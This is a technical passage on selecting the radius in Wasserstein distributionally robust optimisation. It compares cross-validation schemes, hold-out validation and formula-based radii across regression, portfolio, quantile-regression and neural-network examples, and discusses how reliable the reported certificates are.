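Useful radii can differ by orders of magnitude, so the grid should span several. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use 28 values: zero, 0.001 to 0.009, 0.01 to 0.09, and 0.1 to 0.9. A finer or wider grid made little difference to their results. With five folds, this grid requires 140 training runs, plus a final one on all the data.

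The selected radius suits a training set containing 80% of the samples. If the best radius shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of training samples, the selected radius is about 12% too large for the full dataset, which is usually a minor error.

### Averaging radii or averaging losses

There are two common ways to combine results from the k folds. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn find the best radius in each fold and average the k radii. Standard software such as scikit-learn averages the k validation losses at each candidate radius and picks the radius with the lowest average. *Residuals-based distributionally robust optimization with covariate information* (Kannan, Bayraksan and Luedtke, 2020) also averages the losses.

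One unusual fold can dominate the average of the radii selected in each fold. If four folds select 0.01 and the fifth selects 0.9, the average is 0.188, which no fold selected. If the losses at each radius are averaged instead, the fifth fold moves the choice away from 0.01 only if its own loss falls by more than the other four losses rise in total.

The rules also differ in large samples, as the earlier regression with Y = X + noise shows. The robust coefficient there is approximately θ̂ − ε, and the expected loss is lowest at radius zero. Let βₖ be the least-squares coefficient from fold k alone and αₖ the coefficient from the other four folds. Apart from a constant, the validation loss in fold k is approximately

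(αₖ − ε − βₖ)².

The best radius for fold k is therefore αₖ − βₖ, or zero if this difference is negative. Since αₖ is approximately the average of the other four folds' coefficients, the five differences sum to about zero. The averaged loss is lowest at a radius of about zero, which is the right answer. Averaging the five best radii instead gives a positive number, because a fold with a negative difference contributes zero and cannot offset the positive ones.

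The table shows large-sample approximations for this regression. Its last row uses each training set's best radius, which depends on the true coefficient.

| Method | Average radius | Expected excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 1.0/n |
| Hold-out (80/20), no retraining | 1.0/√n | 3.1/n |
| Five folds, averaged radii | 1.0/√n | 2.1/n |
| Five folds, averaged losses | about 0 | 1.0/n |
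| Oracle radius for each training set | 0.4/√n | 0.5/n |

Averaging the radii doubles the excess loss here. The hold-out method triples it, because it trains on fewer samples and relies on a single noisy comparison. When the best radius is well above zero, few folds select zero, and the two ways of combining folds give similar results. Averaging the losses is therefore the safer default.

### The ten-asset experiment

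Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn tested cross-validation on the ten-asset portfolio problem from the section on fixed radii. Each asset's return is the sum of a random factor shared by all assets and one specific to that asset, and assets with higher expected returns are riskier. They compared an 80/20 hold-out, five-fold cross-validation and the oracle radius, using 200 simulated training sets at each sample size. To find the oracle radius, they evaluated the portfolio for every radius in the grid on 200,000 new samples.

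In the simulations, the out-of-sample loss consistently fell as the radius grew from zero to a critical value and then rose, so some robustness was useful in this problem. With the hold-out radius, the robust portfolios tended to have a lower out-of-sample loss than ordinary training and to do better than a competing robust method, whose ambiguity set contains the distributions that pass a goodness-of-fit test. Five-fold cross-validation lowered the loss slightly further but took about five times as much computation. It also made the certificates noticeably higher and more reliable.

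Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn plot the results for the oracle radius beside the others but don't state the size of the gap. Using five folds improved on the hold-out method, which shows that the hold-out method fell short of the oracle.

The radii from hold-out, cross-validation and the oracle all fell roughly as 1/√n, much faster than the n^(−1/10) rate for covering the true distribution of ten assets.

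Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn suggest that 1/√n is probably the optimal rate for shrinking the radius. They argue that even with only one possible portfolio, the average training loss approaches the expected loss at this rate, so a radius that shrinks faster would not make the certificate converge faster. This argument concerns the certificate and does not address which portfolio has the lowest loss.

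This finding is also compatible with the earlier result that the radius with the lowest expected loss is of order 1/n for smooth losses, because the two concern different quantities. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn find the oracle radius for each training set separately and then average. In the one-feature regression, the oracle radius is θ̂ − 1 if the least-squares coefficient θ̂ is too high, and zero otherwise. This averages 0.4/√n. But using 0.4/√n for every training set would make the expected excess loss 16% higher than with ordinary training. The oracle halves the excess loss only because it shrinks the coefficient in exactly those training sets where the coefficient is too high.

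Cross-validation can't identify those training sets because it compares folds with one another, and in this regression the differences between folds are almost independent of the error in their average, θ̂. The selected radius can therefore have the right size on average without being right for the given dataset.

### Radii for quantile regression

Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*, tracked the radii over a wider range of sample sizes. Quantile regression predicts a percentile of the outcome, such as the 90th, instead of its mean. Its loss penalises predictions that are too low and too high at different rates. For the 90th percentile, the loss per unit of error is 0.9 if the prediction is too low and 0.1 if it is too high.

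Cross-validating the radius ε in this model tunes a penalty on the coefficients and a shift in the intercept together. For the 90th percentile with an order-2 ball, robust training adds a penalty of 0.3ε times the norm of the coefficients, where the norm includes an extra entry of 1 for the outcome. It also raises the intercept by 1.33ε times the same norm. The higher intercept helps in small samples, where ordinary quantile regression tends to underestimate high percentiles. In simulations with 30 features and 50 or 100 samples, robust training at its best radius had a lower test loss than the penalty alone at its best weight.

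To compare ways of choosing the radius, Zhang and colleagues simulated data with 30 features at 28 sample sizes from 10 to 10,000, with 100 trials for each. They recorded three radii from a grid between 0.001 and 2:

- the average radius from five-fold cross-validation;
- the average radius with the lowest loss on 10,000 test samples, which serves as the oracle;
- the smallest radius at which the certificate was a valid upper bound in at least 95% of trials.

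All three fell at a rate of approximately 1/√n, as in the portfolio experiment. The oracle radius is again an average over separate training sets, so the agreement means cross-validation follows the typical size of the oracle radius as data accumulate. The agreement doesn't measure how much extra loss the modeller incurs by using cross-validation instead of the oracle.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a radius of order 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor, makes the certificate valid with a chosen probability. The rate matches the experiment, but the constant is far too large. With 30 features and 10,000 samples, the formula gives a radius above 20 for any percentile, ten times the largest value in the grid, so a modeller who trusts the rate still needs data to find the constant.

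### Neural networks and the cost of tuning

Neural networks take much longer to train, which limits the number of candidate radii. *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (Laplante, Hikida and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that infer a scientific simulator's parameters from its output. The network trains on simulated pairs of parameters and data, and returns a probability distribution over the parameters, called the posterior. When simulations are scarce, the posterior is often overconfident, so a region that should contain the true parameters 95% of the time contains them less often. Robust training here minimises the small-radius approximation of the worst-case loss from the first section.

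Laplante and colleagues hold out 10% of the simulations for validation and search for a radius between 0.001 and 10. They use Bayesian optimisation instead of a grid, fitting a statistical model to the results so far and using it to propose the next candidate. They score each candidate by miscalibration, which measures how far the posterior's probabilities differ from the actual frequencies, rather than by the loss. After ten candidates, they retrain on all simulations with the best one.

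For one benchmark, called Two Moons, they compared this radius with two alternatives, using 1,024 simulations:

| Method | Radius | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Formula for a ball that contains the true distribution with 95% probability | 8.90 | almost none |
| Bootstrap estimate of the distance to the true distribution | 0.129 | 34 seconds |
| Hold-out validation | about 0.001 | over 1,000 seconds |

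The formula's radius of 8.90 is too large to be useful here. About 95% of the data lie in a four-dimensional cube with sides of 2.24 and a diagonal of 4.48. A ball of radius 8.90 around any distribution on this cube contains every other distribution on it, so the data no longer restrict the worst case. Even with 16,384 simulations, the formula gives 5.11, which is still larger than the diagonal.

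The hold-out radius is about a hundred times smaller than the bootstrap radius and lies near the lower end of the search range, so the best radius could be even smaller, or zero. This is plausible because ordinary training was already fairly well calibrated on this benchmark. Since the criterion was miscalibration, we can't tell from the comparison how close the hold-out radius is to the one with the lowest loss.

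A predator-prey simulator needed far more robustness. With 2,048 simulations, test loss was lowest at a radius of 0.14. Laplante and colleagues found that the selected radius usually fell with more simulations but varied widely between tasks, so sample size alone cannot determine it.

The choice of criterion mattered too. On the predator–prey task, selecting the radius by miscalibration gave posteriors whose regions contained the true parameters about as often as they should. Selecting it by the loss, or by the coverage error of the 95% region alone, gave more cautious posteriors. The coverage error fell almost steadily as the radius grew, so minimising it selects radii that are too large. With 1,024 simulations, selecting by miscalibration still left the posterior slightly overconfident, and Laplante and colleagues suggest that a larger radius might have corrected this.

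Selecting the radius took most of the computing time in the predator–prey task:

| Simulations | Ordinary training | Robust training, radius given | Robust training with selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 73 seconds | 93 seconds | 1,521 seconds |
| 16,384 | 826 seconds | 976 seconds | 13,138 seconds |

Robustness added less than 30% to the training time, but searching for a radius multiplied the total time by 13 to 16. With 16,384 simulations, the procedure took more than three and a half hours.

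### Replacing the radius search by a line

In some decision problems, even a single robust solution is expensive. Meng, Cory-Wright and Wiesemann (2026), in *A Shrinkage Path Heuristic for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, avoid most of the work by cross-validating a position on a line instead of a radius. One end of the line is the decision from ordinary training. The other is the decision that minimises the largest possible loss over all data values, which is what robust training approaches as the radius goes to infinity. A number λ between 0 and 1 mixes the two:

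decision = (1 − λ) × ordinary decision + λ × fully robust decision.

Suppose the newsvendor from the earlier sections knows that demand cannot exceed 100. His fully robust order is 75. If the 75th percentile of past demand is 40, then λ = 0.2 gives an order of 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 75 = 47.

The fully robust decision depends only on the loss and the range of possible data, so the modeller computes it once. For each fold, the modeller computes the ordinary decision and, at each λ, the validation loss, which is a simple average. With five folds and 31 candidate radii, the usual method solves 155 robust problems before the final one. Using the line requires one fully robust solution and six ordinary ones, one for each fold and one for all the data.

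Meng and colleagues compared the two methods in two applications, each with 100 simulated training sets per problem size. The first was a newsvendor problem with 8 to 20 products and 15 past observations of demand. The line achieved about 85% to 110% of the median improvement that cross-validated Wasserstein robustness made over ordinary training, and it was about a thousand times faster. With 20 products, the exact robust formulation exceeded 64 gigabytes of memory, so they used a slower algorithm for the comparison.

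The second application was a schedule for 8 to 20 appointments of uncertain length, based on ten past observations. The line achieved only 45% to 70% of the improvement but was one thousand to ten thousand times faster. This result better shows how much improvement the shortcut loses when conditions stay the same, because in the newsvendor test Meng and colleagues deliberately changed the distribution of demand, and no validation fold contained data from the new distribution.

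Intermediate values of λ mattered for these results. Using cross-validation to choose between the two ends alone was among the worst methods in the newsvendor test, and did worse than the line at every size of the scheduling problem. Penalties that shrink the decision towards zero also failed to improve on ordinary training, so the direction of shrinkage matters as well as its amount.

The shortcut requires a finite largest loss, so the data must usually have a known range. The true robust decisions also follow a curve as the radius grows, so a straight line can miss the best one. Because λ does not correspond to a particular radius, a modeller who wants a certificate must still choose a radius for it separately.

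### Radii that vary with the input

A single radius may be unsuitable when the modeller makes a separate decision for each new input. Kannan and colleagues study such problems, such as how much stock a shop should order after seeing the weather forecast. They fit a regression to past data and add its residuals to the prediction for the new input. If the regression predicts sales of 50 for tomorrow's weather and the past residuals were −5, −2 and 7, the scenarios are 45, 48 and 57. The ambiguity set is a ball around these scenarios.

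Error in the fitted regression shifts the whole ball, and this error is larger for unusual inputs. In a linear regression with one standardised input x, the standard error of the predicted mean is proportional to √((1 + x²)/n). It is about three times as large at x = 3 as at x = 0, which is a reason to use a larger radius for unusual inputs.

Validation is harder in this setting because the data rarely contain several outcomes for the same input. Kannan and colleagues construct substitutes with a second regression:

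1. For each fold, fit a regression to the other folds and build scenarios for the new input.
2. Find the robust decision for these scenarios at every candidate radius.
3. Fit another regression to the held-out fold alone, and add its residuals to its prediction for the new input. These values serve as validation outcomes.
4. Select the radius with the lowest validation loss, averaged over the folds.

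With 100 samples and five folds, the second regression has only 20 samples, but larger folds would leave less data for the first. The shop must also repeat the procedure for every new input. With five folds and 28 candidate radii, it would solve 140 robust problems each day before placing its order.

Kannan and colleagues also give two methods that require less computation and select one radius for all inputs. The first cross-validates a robust problem that leaves out the inputs. Its radius tends to zero as data accumulate, which can be a mistake if the regression has the wrong form, because the prediction error then never disappears. The second uses the regression and tries each radius at several inputs from the held-out fold. However, it tests each decision against all outcomes in the fold, including those observed at very different inputs, so it may select a larger radius than necessary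 for a typical input. Kannan and colleagues report that their new selection methods gave better decisions in this setting than the usual cross-validation.

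## Where does cross-validation go wrong with few data?

Cross-validation trains on only part of the data and compares radii on an even smaller part. The smaller training sets cause a modest error that rescaling the radius mostly corrects. Noise in the comparisons is a bigger problem, and in some models it keeps the selected radius from converging even with unlimited data.

### Smaller training sets

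With K folds, the selected radius suits a training set of n(1 − 1/K) samples. If the best radius shrinks like n^(−κ), multiplying the selected radius by (1 − 1/K)^κ adjusts it for retraining on all n samples. Under a 1/√n rule with five folds, this factor is 0.89 and removes the 12% excess from the previous section. The excess would be 5% with ten folds and 41% with two. If the best radius shrinks like 1/n, the selected radius is 25% too large with five folds.

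Skipping the correction rarely matters, because the loss is flat around the best radius. In the earlier regression with 20 uncorrelated features and 200 samples, a radius 25% too large raises the expected excess loss by less than 1%.

The correction depends on how the software defines the penalty. Choudhury and Das (2025), in *Asymptotic Theory of K-fold Cross-validation in Lasso and the validity of Bootstrap*, add the penalty to the sum of squared errors rather than to their mean. With that convention, keeping the same weight when retraining on the full dataset makes the penalty 20% weaker relative to the data. Under a 1/√n rule it should weaken by only 11%, so the modeller should raise the weight by 12%.

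Rescaling doesn't help when each training set has barely more samples than the model has parameters. For least squares with d normal features, n samples and noise of variance one, the expected excess loss is d/(n − d − 1). With 60 features, this is 1.5 for 100 samples but 3.2 for the 80 samples used in each training run of five-fold cross-validation. Cross-validation then exaggerates the harm of small radii. *Is Cross-Validation the Gold Standard to Evaluate Model Performance?* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2024) reports a similar effect in a ridge regression with 1,800 samples and 1,200 features. Five-fold cross-validation overstated the squared error by 5.75 on average, while leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out a single sample at a time, overstated it by only 0.01. The remedy is to use more folds, which requires more training runs.

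### Few validation points

With 30 samples and five folds, each fold has six validation points. The investor in the ten-asset problem cares mostly about the worst 20% of losses. A fold contains 1.2 such losses on average, and 26% of folds contain none.

An average of the worst 20% of losses is also too low when computed from six points. For normal losses with a standard deviation of 1, the estimate averages 1.16, while the true value is 1.40. Pooling the 30 held-out losses at each radius before computing the estimate raises its average to 1.35.

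Every candidate radius is scored on the same validation points, so noise that shifts all the scores equally does not affect the choice. Suppose the predictions of two candidates typically differ by δ, and both candidates are close to the best predictor. For squared error and outcome noise of variance one, their expected losses differ by roughly δ², and the validation noise in this difference is about 2δ/√v, where v is the number of validation points. The comparison is therefore reliable only if δ is well above 2/√v. With six points, 2/√v is about 0.8, so the predictions must differ by at least roughly the standard deviation of the outcome noise.

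Repeating the split reduces the noise. In the one-feature regression Y = X + noise, choosing the radius from one random 80/20 split and retraining on all the data gives an expected excess loss of 4.1/n. Averaging the validation losses over 20 random splits before choosing lowers it to 1.2/n, close to the 1.0/n of ordinary training, but requires 20 times as many training runs.

Repeating cross-validation with different splits removes only the randomness that comes from how the data are split. A disaster that occurs in one of every hundred cases is missing from 74% of datasets with 30 samples, and cross-validation can't detect it in those datasets, however they are split.

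Another common remedy is the one-standard-error rule, which takes the largest radius whose cross-validated loss lies within one standard error of the lowest. This guards against radii that are too small by chance, but the usual version allows radii that are much too large. It uses the standard error of the loss, which is about 1.4/√n in the one-feature regression. Because the loss rises by only about ε², the rule allows radii up to about 1.2 × n^(−1/4), and we saw earlier that bias dominates at this rate. A better version uses the standard error of the difference in loss between the candidate radius and the one with the lowest loss. This is about 2ε/√n, which limits the radius to 2/√n.

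| Rule | Expected excess loss, 100 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| One standard error of the loss | 0.15 | 0.014 |
| One standard error of the difference | 0.05 | 0.0005 |

Both versions do harm here because the best radius is about zero. Leaning towards larger radii makes more sense when most features are irrelevant. In the earlier square-root Lasso example, with one relevant feature out of 20, the best fixed radius is 1.4/√n, which gives an expected excess loss of 4.1/n. Halving the radius raises the expected excess loss to 6.9/n, while increasing the radius by half raises it only to 5.6/n.

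The lowest validation loss also tends to understate the selected predictor's true loss, because the radius is selected partly on noise that happened to favour it. In the one-feature regression with an 80/20 split, the gap averages 5/n, or 0.05 with 100 samples. A modeller who wants to report the loss needs samples that played no part in choosing the radius.

### A constant that does not settle

When the candidate radii stay fixed, the noise matters less as data accumulate. In the one-feature regression, a radius of 0.3 has an expected loss 0.09 higher than a radius of 0.1. With an 80/20 split, the validation noise in this difference is about 0.1 for 100 samples and 0.01 for 10,000, so cross-validation eventually rejects the larger radius.

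Radii of the form c/√n behave differently. The table compares c = 1 with c = 0 on the same regression and split.

| Samples | Average true difference in loss | Validation noise in the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.045 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.00045 |
| 1 million | 0.000001 | 0.0000045 |

The two candidates' predictions differ by δ ≈ 1/√n. By the formulas above, the difference in loss and its noise are then both of order 1/n, so their ratio does not improve as n grows. The selected constant c has the same distribution at every large sample size. It is zero in half of training sets and above 2.5 in 16%.

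When the predictor responds linearly to small changes in the radius, the differences between folds cancel, as in the previous section, so averaging losses over K folds removes this randomness. These differences do not cancel for the Lasso, which can set a coefficient to zero in one fold but not in another.

Choudhury and Das prove that the constant stays random in that case. They study the ordinary Lasso, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty, rather than the root of the squared error plus a penalty, with a fixed number of features. The cross-validated penalty, scaled to correspond to c, converges in distribution to a random variable. This variable minimises a sum over folds of two terms of the same order, one for the true loss and one for the validation noise. Their printed formula for the sum weights training and validation folds equally, which is correct for two folds but not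 for five. The limit is still random after correcting the weights, as long as some true coefficients are zero.

The consequences for prediction are mild. In the example with 20 features, any c between 1 and 2 keeps the expected excess loss below 5.3/n, compared with 4.1/n for the best constant and 20/n for least squares.

Confidence intervals are affected more, because the usual standard errors do not account for the randomness of the penalty. Choudhury and Das propose a bootstrap that generates artificial outcomes and repeats the cross-validation on each resulting dataset, since reusing the original penalty would not be valid. In simulations with 25 features, 12 of them relevant, their nominal 90% confidence region contained the true coefficients in 61% of trials with 30 samples and in 89% with 100.

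### Is cross-validation inconsistent?

Blanchet and colleagues write in their 2021 tutorial that hold-out and leave-one-out validation do not guarantee consistent estimates in regression, and that k-fold cross-validation guarantees them only if k/n tends to one. They therefore doubt that the usual five folds are always appropriate.

The criticism of cross-validation relies on Jun Shao's 1993 paper *Linear Model Selection by Cross-validation*, on choosing among linear models with different sets of features. Shao proved that the probability that leave-one-out cross-validation selects the model with the best predictive ability does not converge to one as the sample grows. To fix this, the modeller must hold out a share of the data that also tends to one.

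A single feature shows why. Let the noise have variance one and the feature a mean square of one, and let β̂ be the least-squares coefficient. The choice is between a model that uses the feature and one that always predicts zero. If each split trains on t samples and we average over many random splits, cross-validation keeps the feature when

n β̂² > 1 + n/t.

A smaller training set makes the estimated coefficient noisier, which counts against the larger model. The next table gives the resulting error rates for any large sample size (middle column) and for 200 samples (last column).

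| Share held out | Keeps a feature with true coefficient 0 | Drops a feature with true coefficient 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 16% | 8% |
| 20% | 13% | 9% |
| 50% | 8% | 14% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 69% |

If the share of samples held out is fixed, the error rate in the middle column does not tend to zero as the number of samples grows. The error rate does tend to zero if the held-out share tends to one, and the model still finds every relevant feature if the number of training samples also goes to infinity. A single partition into five folds keeps the irrelevant feature 21% of the time, which is worse than many random splits with the same held-out share.

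Shao's remedy can increase prediction error more than the problem it is meant to fix. With 200 samples and 20% held out, wrongly keeping irrelevant features adds about 0.003 to the expected loss, averaged over all training sets. With 90% held out, the feature with coefficient 0.2 is dropped in most training sets, which adds 0.04 to the expected loss each time.

The tutorial's wording also obscures the theorem, which requires the fraction of samples held out to approach one. In "k-fold", k is the number of folds, so a ratio k/n close to one would mean leave-one-out, the method that Shao showed to fail. The tutorial does use k for the number of folds, since it later says that the modeller must solve k optimisation problems. Other authors use different terms for the two. Ping Zhang writes "delete-d" for holding out d samples and "r-fold" for using r folds. In a 2007 paper on comparing regression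 methods, Yang describes Shao's result as one about "delete-k" cross-validation, which separates two correct models poorly unless k/n tends to one.

Yang adds that the requirement is weaker when at least one of the competing methods converges more slowly than 1/√n, as flexible nonparametric methods do. The training and validation parts can then be similar in size, and sometimes the training part can be much larger. This follows from the earlier formulas, since the difference in loss, δ², exceeds its noise, 2δ/√v, once δ is large relative to 1/√v. If both methods converge at the 1/√t rate, δ is of order 1/√t, so the validation set must be much larger than the training set. If one method converges more slowly, δ is larger and a moderate validation set is enough.

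The best selection method also depends on whether one of the candidate models is correct. *An Asymptotic Theory for Linear Model Selection* (Shao, 1997) sorts the methods into three classes by their behaviour in large samples. One class works when some model with a fixed number of features is exactly right. Leave-one-out belongs to a class that works when no such model exists, which is probably more common in practice.

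A cross-validated robust predictor can still be consistent in the sense used here, which requires only that the radius tend to zero. Choudhury and Das prove the corresponding result for the Lasso. With a fixed number of folds, the selected penalty per sample tends to zero with probability one, and the coefficients converge to the true ones at the 1/√n rate. They also prove that the same procedure does not reliably identify the relevant features. Shao's objection therefore applies to modellers who want to know which features matter, not to those who only want good predictions.

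### Prediction error of the cross-validated Lasso

These results assume a fixed number of features, whereas the Lasso is most useful when there are many. Early theory for that case was weak. *Prediction error of cross-validated Lasso* (Chatterjee and Jafarov, 2015) gave a general upper bound on the prediction error for a variant of two-fold cross-validation, but the bound shrinks only like n^(−1/4).

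Chetverikov, Liao and Chernozhukov (2016), in *On Cross-Validated Lasso*, proved a much better bound for the standard procedure with a fixed number of folds. Let p be the number of features, which may be far larger than n, and s the number with nonzero coefficients. With normal noise, the root mean squared difference between predicted and true means is at most of order

√(s log p / n) × √(log(pn)).

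The first factor is the fastest rate any method can guarantee, so cross-validation falls short of that rate by at most the second factor. With 400 features and 400 samples, the second factor is 3.5, which is large enough to matter, but the simulations suggest that the actual gap is much smaller.

Standard proofs for the Lasso assume a penalty large enough to outweigh the chance correlations between the noise and the features, but cross-validation usually selects a smaller one. In most of the simulated settings, the selected penalty violated this condition in more than 99% of trials. Chetverikov and colleagues therefore take a new approach. They start from the low validation loss of the selected penalty, which bounds the errors of the predictors trained on the folds. They then show that these predictors have few nonzero coefficients, and that the predictor trained on all the data is close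 to a weighted average of them.

Their simulations used five folds, 100 or 400 samples, and 40, 100 or 400 features, of which four were relevant. They repeated each experiment 5,000 times. The average error with cross-validation was very close to the lowest average error of any fixed penalty, and the gap narrowed as the sample size increased. With 100 samples and 40 features, though, the selected model usually had between 5 and 30 features instead of four.

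Chetverikov and colleagues also tested a penalty from a formula, using the true noise level. In units of the radius, the formula is

ε = 1.1 × Φ⁻¹(1 − α/(2p)) / √n, with α = 0.1.

This is the high-dimensional rule from the section on formulas, with a safety factor of 1.1. It gives a smaller radius than profile inference at the same α, but its error was still much larger than cross-validation's in most settings. This is good evidence that such formulas over-regularise when the aim is prediction.

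The theorem concerns the ordinary Lasso, but the robust predictor is the square-root Lasso. A square-root Lasso with radius ε has the same solution as an ordinary Lasso that minimises mean squared error with a penalty weight of 2ε times the root mean squared residual. That residual varies between folds, so the proof does not carry over directly, but there is little reason to expect different behaviour.

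### Why training loss cannot replace validation

Iyengar and colleagues compared cross-validation with reusing the training data as ways to estimate a trained model's loss. They proved that for large samples, K-fold cross-validation with a fixed K is never better than the training loss, either in the order of its bias or in the coverage of its confidence intervals.

Training loss underestimates the true loss, and K-fold loss overestimates it because its models are trained on less data. For models with a fixed number of parameters, both biases are of order 1/n, much smaller than the random error, which is of order 1/√n. For slowly converging models, the K-fold bias can be the larger of the two. The table shows how often nominal 90% intervals contained the true loss in simulations.

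| Model | Samples | Training loss | Five folds | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 4,800 | 88% | 89% | 89% |
| Random forest | 9,600 | 85% | 42% | 90% |
| Portfolio choice with few nearest neighbours | 9,600 | 0% | 66% | 89% |

In the last row, each decision is based on so few samples that the model nearly memorises them, and the training loss is far too low.

These results do not carry over to choosing a radius. Ordinary training minimises the training loss by definition, so no positive radius can achieve a lower one. Similarly, Iyengar and colleagues note that choosing the ridge regression penalty by training loss always gives zero, and they caution that a method can be good for evaluating models without being good for selecting them.

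An estimate with a large bias can still select well if the bias is similar at every radius. In the regression with 20 features and 200 samples, the averages are approximately:

| Measure | Radius 0 | Radius 0.096 |
|---|---|---|
| True loss | 1.100 | 1.092 |
| Training loss | 0.900 | 0.908 |
| Five-fold loss | 1.125 | 1.113 |

Cross-validation overstates the loss at both radii, but on average it ranks them correctly. Training loss ranks them in the wrong order because overfitting makes it too low, and the larger radius reduces this bias by reducing overfitting. The corrected training loss from the section on formulas estimates the bias separately at each radius, so it can select a positive radius.

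### Dependent data

The theory so far assumes independent samples. In a time series, neighbouring observations resemble each other, and randomly chosen folds put the neighbours of almost every validation point into the training set. Training and validation data then share many chance errors. A predictor that has learned those errors scores well in validation, so the selected radius is too small.

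Suppose we fit the earlier regression with 20 features to 2,000 daily observations. Suppose also that the noise and each feature have a correlation of 0.9 with their own values the day before, which decays geometrically over longer gaps. The products of noise and feature, which determine the errors in the coefficients, then have a correlation of 0.9², or 0.81, from one day to the next. This multiplies the variance of the coefficients by (1 + 0.81)/(1 − 0.81), or about 9.5, so the coefficients are only about as precise as they would be with 210 independent samples.

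The best radius is therefore about 0.09. Cross-validation with random folds selects a radius of about 0.012, the same as for independent data, because the slow errors cancel out when training and validation folds are compared. That radius lowers the expected excess loss by 2%, compared with about 8% for the best radius.

The remedy is to make each fold a continuous block of time and to leave the days next to it out of the training data. In the example, the correlation between products falls below 1% after 22 days. With five folds of 400 days, a gap of that length on both sides removes at most 44 of the 1,600 training days. The same principle applies to other kinds of dependence. If a hospital dataset contains several records per patient, all of a patient's records belong in the same fold.

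For forecasting, a modeller may prefer to train only on data from before each validation block, which makes the early training sets short. If she divides the series into six blocks and validates on each of the last five, the training sets contain half the data on average. Under a 1/√n rule, the selected radius is then about 40% too large for the full series, so the fold-size correction matters more than with ordinary folds.

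Dependence also changes the radius from profile inference. Blanchet and colleagues point to an extension for portfolio choice and note that their limit theorem needs only a law of large numbers and a central limit theorem, which hold for many dependent series. For such series, the covariance matrix of the gradients must include the covariances between days. In the example, this multiplies the profile radius by √9.5, or about 3.1.

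## How can the radius make the reported bound reliable?

A modeller who reports the certificate claims that the predictor's loss on new data will not exceed it. Cross-validation does not use the certificate, so it can select a radius that gives accurate predictions but a certificate that the loss often exceeds.

The earlier regression with 20 uncorrelated features and 200 samples shows how often. The table gives approximate averages over training sets.

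| Radius | Certificate | Out-of-sample loss | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 2% |
| 0.096 (lowest expected loss) | 1.09 | 1.09 | 50% |
| 0.20 | 1.30 | 1.10 | 95% |
| 0.28 (profile inference) | 1.45 | 1.13 | 99% |

Training loss underestimates the loss on new data by 0.2 on average, and it varies by about 0.1 from one training set to the next. The best radius for prediction raises the certificate above the training loss by almost exactly 0.2, so the certificate is right on average but too low for half of all training sets. Guarding against this variation requires a radius twice as large, which eliminates the small gain in accuracy from robust training.

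The conflict between minimizing expected loss and making the bound reliable grows with the sample size, because the average shortfall shrinks like 1/n but the variation shrinks only like 1/√n. With 20,000 samples, the radius with the lowest expected loss is 0.00095, while 95% reliability requires a radius of about 0.009.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn found a closer link between low out-of-sample loss and reliability in their ten-asset portfolio simulations. Reliability rose steeply towards 100% near the radius with the lowest out-of-sample loss. They saw this in every simulation but could not prove it. Even in these simulations, reliability is still rising steeply at a radius tuned for low loss, so a slightly smaller radius makes the certificate much less reliable.

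### Covering the true distribution

The oldest guarantee comes from a ball large enough to contain the true distribution P. Assume that the data have light tails, as in the consistency theorem, and choose a failure probability β. For data of dimension m above 2 and a large enough sample, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn set

ε = ( log(c₁/β) / (c₂n) )^(1/m),

where c₁ and c₂ depend only on the dimension and the tails of P. With this radius, the ball contains P with probability at least 1 − β, and the certificate is then valid. The guarantee holds at every such sample size and for every loss, including losses that the modeller thinks of later.

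They advise against using this radius in practice, for three reasons:

- The constants come from a proof that is not tight, so the ball misses P much less often than β.
- The certificate can be valid even when the ball misses P.
- The formula does not use the training data, which may show that a smaller ball is enough.

The second reason can matter most. In the earlier task of estimating the centre of a ten-dimensional cube from 1,000 samples under squared-distance loss, the expected loss is 0.83. Covering P requires a radius of at least 0.21, which gives a certificate of about 1.26. But the average training loss is already accurate to within about 1%, and a radius of 0.008 makes the certificate 95% reliable.

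Guo points out that the small radius suits only one loss and one set of possible decisions, so the modeller has to recalculate it for every new problem.

### A 1/√n radius without covering P

Later theorems are about the worst-case loss itself instead of the distance to P. A simplified version of the argument shows why the rate no longer depends on the dimension.

Suppose the loss is smooth, with a gradient that changes by at most M per unit of distance in the data. Let S(θ) again be the root mean squared gradient. By moving each sample in proportion to its gradient, the adversary in an order-2 ball can raise the average loss by at least

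εS(θ) − ½Mε².

Suppose also that, with probability 1 − β, the expected loss exceeds the training loss by at most C/√n for all parameters at once. The certificate is then valid once the worst-case loss exceeds the training loss by at least C/√n, which requires a radius of roughly C/(S√n). Any larger radius also works, because the worst-case loss never falls as the ball grows.

The constant C reflects how flexible the class of models is. It often increases with the number of parameters, which in a linear model equals the number of features. High dimension therefore still makes the radius larger, but the radius no longer shrinks as slowly as n^(−1/m).

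Rui Gao proved bounds of this type for broad classes of losses, but with extra error terms that disappear only as the radius goes to zero, so the true loss can slightly exceed the reported bound. *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2023) removes these terms. It proves that once the radius exceeds a constant times 1/√n, the reported bound is at least the true loss for every model in the class, with the chosen probability.

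Their assumptions are fairly strong. The data must lie in a bounded convex set, and P must lie some distance from its edge. The losses must be twice differentiable, with bounded derivatives that do not change abruptly, which excludes many neural networks. The root mean squared gradient of the loss with respect to the data must also stay above some positive number for all models, since the adversary cannot raise a loss that is flat in the data. Logistic regression violates this condition if its coefficients can all be zero, because the loss is then the same for every input.

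Le and Malick removed the smoothness assumption. Their theorem requires a bounded data space, continuous losses and a class of models that is not too rich, as measured by Dudley's entropy. It also requires the critical radius from the first section to be positive. These conditions allow support vector machines, clustering and most neural networks with bounded parameters.

They measure the radius by the average transport cost and show that a cost of order 1/√n is enough. This makes ε of order 1/√n when the cost is the distance, but of order n^(−1/4) when it is the squared distance, because the cost is then ε². For smooth losses and order-2 balls, the theorem by Azizian and colleagues therefore gives a much smaller radius than theirs.

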